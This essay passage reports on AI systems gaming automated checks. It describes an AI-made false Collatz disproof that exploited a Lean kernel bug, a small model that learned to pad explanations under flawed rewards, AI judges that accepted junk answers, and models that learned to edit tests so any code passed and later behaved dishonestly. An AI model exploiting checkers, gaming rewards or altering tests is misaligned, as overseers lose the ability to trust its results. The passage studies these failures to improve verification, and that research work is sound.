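Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, similarly point out that an AI translating a written proof into Lean can change the argument until it passes Lean's check, so passing doesn't show that the written argument was right. They also prove that no program can resolve every ambiguity in mathematical prose. This matters less for the Riemann hypothesis, because Alpöge offered the Lean code itself as the proof.

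### Errors in the proof checker

The checker can be wrong too. In July 2026 someone used AI to produce a false disproof of the Collatz conjecture, an open problem about a simple rule for generating numbers, and Lean accepted it. De Moura (2026), Lean's creator, explains in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* that the proof exploited a missing check in the kernel, the part of Lean that makes the final decision on whether a proof is valid. The proof also passed a slightly outdated version of a second, independent checker because of an unrelated bug. Three days later another user reduced it to a short proof of a contradiction, and the developers had a fix ready within an hour of the report.

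Two independent checkers failed on the same proof. This would be very unlikely by chance, but someone trying to get past both can look for an argument that exploits a bug in each. According to de Moura, nobody can rule out that the model had seen a public report of the second bug.

Lean now comes with four additional checkers. Claude wrote one of them under close human supervision and proved that this checker cannot accept a contradiction, assuming that standard set theory is consistent. In *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (2026), de Moura adds that a version written in another programming language guards against faults in the software that runs the first. Checkers of both kinds examined the proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

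*Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug* records a $256 bet between two specialists on whether formal checks and expert review will catch flawed AI-written proofs. Max, who has worked on formal verification for about eight years, bets that within a year an AI-written proof of an important result will pass the checks, survive at least 48 hours of expert attention and turn out to be flawed. He expects models trained against Lean to learn to cheat it, as models have done with other automatic rewards. Thomas, who writes tools for Lean, also expects models to cheat, but he bets that experts will notice in time, because a trick that gets past one checker tends to look odd when someone inspects the proof in another way.

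### Training against a flawed check

Most automatic checks are much weaker than Lean. A test suite may miss mistakes, and checking only the final answer can't detect bad reasoning that happens to reach the right one. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) cites AI judges that accepted strings of symbols or stock opening phrases as good answers. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) cites research finding that 28.5% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a widely used test of programming ability, accept at least one incorrect solution.

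Arunkumar and colleagues studied what a model learns from a flawed check. This is usually hard to measure because there is no perfect check for comparison, so they chose a task small enough for a program to work out every right answer. A set of rules determines whether an AI agent's action is allowed or blocked, based on ten features such as the agent's role and the destination of its data. The model has to explain each decision by naming the features that caused it. There are only 124,416 combinations of feature values, so the program can calculate exactly which features mattered in each case.

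The true score rewards explanations that name all the relevant features and no irrelevant ones. It combines precision, the share of named features that are relevant, with recall, the share of relevant features that the explanation names:

score = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose the rules block a message because of three features. An explanation that names only those three features scores 1. One that names eight features, including the right three, has a precision of 3/8 and a recall of 1, so it scores about 0.55.

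The team trained a small language model (4 billion parameters) for 150 steps against the exact check and against several flawed ones. One flawed check tested only whether the named features were enough to settle the decision. Another tested whether any relevant feature was missing, and a third tested only whether the model gave the right decision. The table shows the results on rules the model had not seen in training. The model's true score before training was 0.731.

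| What the check rewards | Score from that check | True score |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly the right features | 0.871 | 0.871 |
| Enough features to settle the decision | 0.940 | 0.667 |
| No relevant feature missing | 0.974 | 0.692 |
| The right decision | 1.000 | 0.714 |

The model learned to pad its explanations under two of the flawed checks, because naming more features could never lower its score. The explanations got worse while the reported score approached its maximum.

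The check on decisions failed in another way. The model nearly always gave the right decision, so all its answers received the same reward. The training method relies on differences between rewards. In 137 of the 150 steps there were none, so the model learned nothing from feedback on its decisions, even though its explanations were still poor.

Training worked about as well with some flawed checks, including one that used a language model to read the explanations and report which features they named, and one that confused a few similar features. These checks still usually ranked better explanations above worse ones.

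Before training, developers could test a check by writing pairs of answers of known quality and counting how often the check prefers the worse one. The check that asked only for enough features did so in about 21% of pairs, and the check on decisions did no better than chance. But developers need to know which answers are better, and for most tasks they would have to ask people.

Flawed checks of the first kind also did damage in all ten of the team's repeat runs, and the damage was clear in seven. The amount varied between runs, and the team could not explain why. The experiment used small models and one narrow task, so it is better evidence of how the cheating develops than of how much cheating to expect in a leading system.

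It also qualifies the point that Shah conceded to Garrabrant. The exact check gives feedback on reasons without a human rater, because a program can calculate which reasons are right. This is possible for a short list of access rules, but nobody has written a program that can do the same for an argument about physics, let alone one about medical advice.

### Where automatic checks run out

Developers can extend automatic checks to more tasks by writing down exactly what they want. *Safeguarded AI programme thesis v2*, from the British research funder ARIA, describes tools that would let large groups of AI agents produce formally verified work. One of the programme's open questions is how to express safety requirements for more kinds of systems. Answering it is a modern version of the work on clear specifications that Kumar and Garrabrant wanted, and it involves the difficulty they described.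 A proof can show that software meets its specification, but people have to decide whether the specification is right.

If a check covers only part of a task, a model may learn to make confident claims about the rest without support. *Honesty Is a Race* (2026) studies a reward given to a model for declaring a program correct without proof, whether or not the declaration is true. A model trained this way can get more reward by declaring the program correct than by looking for a mistake it may not find.

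Models that learn to cheat on one task may also misbehave on others. Li and colleagues describe programming environments with small faults, in which models learned during training to edit the tests so that any code would pass. They cite research from 2025 in which some of these models went on to behave dishonestly and harmfully in situations unrelated to programming.

Neither Shah's test nor Garrabrant's would have identified this task as a likely source of dishonesty towards people, because the task was programming and the reward came from a program. The result doesn't refute Garrabrant's original idea, since these models had learned about people from text before the training began. An AI that knew nothing about people could still have cheated on the programming tests, but it would have found it much harder to deceive anyone.
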